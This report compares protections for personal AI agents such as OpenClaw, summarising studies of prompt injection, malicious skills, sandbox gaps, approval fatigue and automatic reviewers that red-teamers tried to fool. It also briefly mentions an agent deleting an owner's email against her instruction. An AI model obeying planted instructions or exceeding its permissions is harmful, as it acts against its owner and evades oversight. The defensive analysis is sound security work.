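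## Which of these measures would protect agent users?

No single measure from package registries or browsers would protect agent users from all of exposed gateways, malicious skills, prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. Closed network defaults keep intruders away from the gateway, and registry rules keep out some malicious skills, but neither helps when an email contains hostile instructions or the agent deletes the wrong files. Limits on the agent itself can reduce all of these harms, but most such limits also make the agent less useful.

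### What is different about an agent

Unlike a browser extension, which runs code that someone wrote in advance, an agent decides what to do as it works, and it reads its owner's instructions and strangers' text through the same channel. Wang and colleagues point out that a planted instruction can affect much more than one answer, because an agent that accepts a new goal will also plan and choose tools to suit it. Ordinary computers can mark parts of their memory as data that must never run as a program, but according to Pirch and colleagues, language models have no widely adopted equivalent.

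Checks before publication are less reliable for skills than for code, because a reviewer who approves a skill's text hasn't seen the commands the model will later choose.

Because agents can install add-ons themselves, an agent could find a skill, install it and follow it to finish a task before its owner sees any warning. A warning on the registry's website is therefore not enough, and the installer itself has to refuse dangerous skills. OpenClaw has adopted this rule for releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined.

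Much of an agent's value comes from the access that makes it dangerous. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier.

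### How the measures compare

In the table, "strong" means that a measure would stop most cases of a harm, "partial" that it would stop some cases or limit the damage, and "weak" that it would stop few cases. A dash means no meaningful protection, judged from how the measure works. The letters show the main basis for the other ratings: A for evidence from agents, O for evidence from packages or browser extensions, and R for reasoning alone.

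| Measure | Exposed gateway | Malicious skill | Prompt injection | Agent's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed network defaults | Strong (R) | – | – | – |
| Publisher identity | – | Weak (O) | – | – |
| Scanning before installation | – | Partial (A) | – | – |
| Release delays | – | Partial (O) | – | – |
| Declared permissions | – | Weak (O) | Partial (O) | Partial (R) |
| Sandboxing | Partial (R) | Partial (A) | Partial (A) | Partial (R) |
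| Narrowly scoped credentials | Partial (R) | Partial (R) | Partial (R) | Partial (R) |
| Approval by the owner | – | Weak (A) | Weak (A) | Weak (A) |
| Automatic review of actions | – | Partial (R) | Partial (A) | Partial (A) |

### Closed gateways and registry rules

An outsider can't connect directly to a gateway that accepts only local connections. This protection is incomplete, because the one-click flaw could still be exploited through the owner's browser. OpenClaw already uses this setting by default for ordinary installations, so most of the remaining benefit would go to people using containers or rented servers. The inconvenience is small, since owners can still reach the agent through Telegram. They need a private network such as Tailscale only to open its control panel from elsewhere.

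Proof of a publisher's identity would have done little against ClawHavoc, because the attackers published from their own accounts. It would help more against someone who hijacked a skill that people already trusted. OpenClaw is considering higher levels of trust for official packages and known publishers. Agents could then be limited to those publishers when installing skills without a user's approval, though this would make it harder for new publishers to find users.

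Scanning removed much of ClawHub's crude malware, but it missed some harmful skills, and its false alarms wasted honest publishers' time. Scanning also protects only people who install from ClawHub. Owners can also get plugins from GitHub or from a file someone sends them, and the OpenClaw project hasn't decided how to extend scanning to those plugins.

A seven-day release delay would probably have kept out most of the malicious ClawHavoc skills, because the maintainers removed the ones they knew about within days. The delay would have to cover a skill's first version, which pnpm's default does not. It wouldn't stop a skill that downloads new instructions after the delay ends.

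Owners would have to wait a week for new skills, which seems tolerable for most tasks. Delaying OpenClaw's own updates would be a mistake, because it would leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

### Would permissions work for skills?

Chrome's permissions were better at protecting benign extensions from hostile websites than at stopping malicious developers. A benign skill that reads a hostile email faces a similar threat, so permissions may be more useful against prompt injection than against malicious skills.

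Pirch and colleagues recommend that skills declare their permissions and that the framework enforce them whenever the agent uses a tool. A weather skill shouldn't be able to read private email, for instance, and a spreadsheet skill shouldn't need an unrestricted shell. Such detailed controls are still uncommon, and even IronClaw has only four broad permissions.

The shared conversation makes permissions harder to enforce. If the weather skill can't send email but another skill can, hostile text in a weather report could cause the model to use the email skill without either skill exceeding its permissions. To prevent this, the framework would also have to track where text came from and limit what the agent can do after reading it.

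OpenClaw recommends a simpler version of this idea, in which a separate agent without tools reads untrusted material and passes a summary to the main agent. The separate agent can't run commands, but its summary could still contain a hostile instruction. The summary may also leave out details, and the owner has to pay for a second model.

### Testing agents like operating systems

Pirch and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy provide the most direct comparison of agent protections. They argue that an agent framework should treat its model the way an operating system treats a user. The user may be tricked, so the system has to enforce its limits whatever the user asks for.

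The researchers divided agents like OpenClaw into four groups and tested the most-starred project in each. OpenClaw represented general-purpose agents, IronClaw those built for security, Nanobot those with very little code, and NemoClaw those that wrap an existing agent in a restricted environment. They used the recommended default settings where possible. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default because it works only on Linux, but its developers recommend it, so the researchers turned it on.

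Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the team restored to a clean state before every test. Monitoring software recorded operating system events, such as a change to a protected file, so the results didn't depend on the agent's account of its actions. The team tried 16 attacks up to three times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Eleven came from someone who could already message the agent, and five used a malicious skill.

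For each agent, the table gives the number of attacks that succeeded out of those that applied. Some attacks didn't apply because the agent lacked the feature they targeted.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot, sandbox on | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
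| Sandboxing of files, settings and passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Control over messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and security checks | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. All five attacks on files, settings and passwords worked on OpenClaw, but only one worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot. A small mistake in IronClaw's otherwise effective sandbox let an attacker change its configuration, and a similarly small one in NemoClaw's revealed its standing instructions.

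Protections inside the agent were much weaker. On all four agents, one user could obtain another user's secret, and the agent could be used to message an unrelated person. NemoClaw keeps OpenClaw away from the rest of the computer, but it runs the same program inside the container, with the same weak separation between conversations and skills.

OpenClaw's maintainers could reasonably object to some of these tests, because they assume that everyone who can message an agent trusts everyone else. The objection is strongest for the three attacks in which one user looked up other users or read or changed their information. It is weaker for the attacks on files and passwords, because a stranger who takes control of the agent through an email could ask for the same things as someone in the chat.

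The choice of model also mattered. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without changes, compared with six of 12 on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks, but the drop from 16 to five on OpenClaw is large. They didn't have the budget to reword the failed attacks, as a determined attacker probably would. A better model makes attacks less likely to work, but users would still need a good sandbox to limit the damage from those that do.

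The team recommends giving each tool only the information it needs, sending sensitive operations through a few tightly controlled routes, filtering every tool's outgoing traffic, and keeping logs that the agent can't alter. Different projects already have some of these protections, so combining them would improve security without new research, but the team didn't build or test a combined system. Its tests used the mid-April 2026 version of OpenClaw, before the changes in version 2.0.

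Choosing a security-focused alternative therefore helps, but it doesn't make an agent safe to share or to trust with any message it receives. Part of IronClaw's advantage comes from having fewer features, which is also a drawback. In May it had about 12,000 GitHub stars, a small fraction of OpenClaw's total.

### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox protects only what is outside it, so it does little to protect a mailbox the owner has connected to the agent. If the agent's gateway is exposed, a sandbox limits what an intruder can reach, but only if it contains the whole agent or the intruder can't turn it off.

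Some sandboxes also cover less than their users may expect. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits shell commands but not the agent's file tools or its connections to outside services. OpenClaw's fs-safe library keeps file operations inside a chosen folder, but OpenClaw warns that it isn't a sandbox, since a plugin with shell access can still run any command. According to OpenClaw, version 2.0 also left a short gap between checking a file's location and using the file. Cyera found the same kind of weakness in OpenShell.

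Putting an agent in a container isn't enough if the container has broad access. In one of the commercial products that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the container allowed unrestricted connections to the internet and kept data from earlier sessions. In the other, the container could reach stored copies of customers' code.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to send stolen data out. OpenClaw offers a tool called Proxyline, which sends the program's web traffic through a filter that the owner controls. The filter can block private addresses, but some kinds of connection and some separate programs can bypass it. A filter also can't stop data from leaving through a permitted service such as email.

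The main drawback of a sandbox is the work of setting it up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. Someone who asks a sandboxed agent to sort their photos must first give it access to the photo folder. This extra step is reasonable because the sandbox keeps the agent out of everything else, but a beginner may just think the agent doesn't work.

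### Does human approval stop attacks?

Approval prompts seem to let an agent keep its broad access while a person makes the dangerous decisions. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested an approval system for OpenClaw in March. The system examined each tool call before it ran. It allowed operations it recognised as safe, checked the rest for signs of known attacks, and required approval for anything it rated medium risk or higher. It blocked the most dangerous operations by default.

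They tried 47 attack scenarios with six models, first without the added system and then with it.

| Model | Stopped without the system | Stopped with the system | Extra scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0 percent | 91.5 percent | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1 percent | 72.3 percent | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9 percent | 65.9 percent | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7 percent | 31.9 percent | 2 |
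| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 percent | 25.5 percent | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0 percent | 19.1 percent | 1 |

The best result, 91.5 percent, was due far more to the model than to the approval system. Across all six models, 156 of the 282 attempts got through without the system, and adding it stopped only 18 (12 percent) of those. An approval prompt can't help if the software doesn't detect that an action is dangerous. The system checked each tool call separately, so it could miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps.

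The experiment also didn't establish whether people would make good decisions. Shan and colleagues left tests with real human operators to future work, so their results mainly measure how well the software spotted attacks.

### How often do people just click "approve"?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best published data on this question. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when the decision was larger.

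Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. During a coding task, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them.

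The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even if ordinary users were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that "prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them" and that after a few minutes users switch to YOLO mode so that work can continue.

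Requiring approval for every action also removes much of the reason to have an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for permission. Asking only before rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting hundreds of emails, would probably work better. The higher rejection rate for plans fits this idea, but Anthropic didn't test it directly.

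### Can another model do the checking?

Automatic review replaces most approval prompts with a second model that checks the agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised that rate by less than one percentage point.

Evidence from real use also favors automatic review over manual approval, but it is less certain. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. Users with different habits or tasks may have chosen different modes, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic also sells the product, though it published enough detail to make the limits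 of the comparison clear.

Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None worked against three Claude models with automatic review. Without the reviewer, only 0.09 percent of attempts worked on average, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that review helps. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's reviewer, although the two modes may differ in other ways.

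Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built attacks to fool Anthropic's reviewer, which missed 12 percent of them before it was improved and 7 percent afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

OpenClaw's optional "auto" setting uses a model to review shell commands before they run. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains that the reviewer sees the command, its folder and the names of stored settings, but not the rest of the task. It can approve a low-risk command once. If it is unsure or unavailable, the request goes to a person, so an overnight task may stop because nobody is awake to answer. The review also takes time and adds model fees. Because the setting covers shell commands, it might not catch an agent deleting email through a separate mail tool.

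### Keeping passwords away from the model

In designs such as OpenClaw's Secret Store, separate software adds the credential after the request has left the model, so the model never receives the credential and can't reveal it. Owners can also limit a protected credential to particular websites, so a hostile instruction to send it to an attacker's server would fail. If the agent needs a new password, the owner can enter it in a masked field instead of typing it into the chat.

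These designs prevent an attacker from copying a credential, but not from misusing it through the agent. If a hijacked agent sends the email service a request to forward a private message, the software will add the correct credential because the request goes to an approved website. The four-agent study found the same gap in NemoClaw, which hides credentials from the agent. The attack that tried to collect passwords failed, but the one that sent an unauthorised message worked.

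Narrower credentials limit misuse as well as theft. Summer Yue wanted her agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait, so a credential that allowed it to read mail but not delete it would have been enough for that step. With that credential, the agent could not have deleted her email even if it lost her instruction. Read access can still expose private messages if the agent has another way to send them out, and an agent without permission to send email can only write drafts.

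This protection takes more work because owners need separate credentials for different tasks. Some services may not offer the limits owners want. According to OpenClaw, its protected route also doesn't work for commands inside containers. An owner who turns on the sandbox may therefore have to give up the Secret Store's best protection for those commands or find another way to supply the credential.

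Companies with more resources can combine these measures. OpenAI describes running persistent agents like OpenClaw with sandboxes, automatic review, separate agent identities, monitoring and trusted services that control the agents. Most people with an agent on a laptop couldn't build such a system, so they depend on the protections the framework turns on by default.

### Why the maintainers leave protections off

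OpenClaw's maintainers assume one trusted owner, and they also think that constant prompts teach people to stop reading them. When it announced automatic review, OpenClaw said it wanted to protect people "without taking away operator choice". The maintainers are testing the setting in public and may make it the default for more users if it proves useful.

The data on approval fatigue support the decision not to ask about every command, but they don't justify leaving out protections that rarely interrupt anyone. A sandbox can block access to most of a laptop without prompting the user, and an automatic reviewer can approve routine commands. If these protections were on by default, owners could still turn them off.

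The maintainers' ready-made secure configuration isn't a good default for most people, because OpenClaw loses much of its appeal without the shell and automation tools. A better default would let the agent work freely in one folder, review riskier commands automatically, and ask the owner before an irreversible action. OpenClaw already has most of the features this would require, including a "workspace" permission level.

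So far, the maintainers have mostly made broad access easier to notice. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* changed the interface to show inherited full access as soon as a session opens. That helps an owner who knows what "Full Access" means, but the change doesn't reduce what the agent can do.
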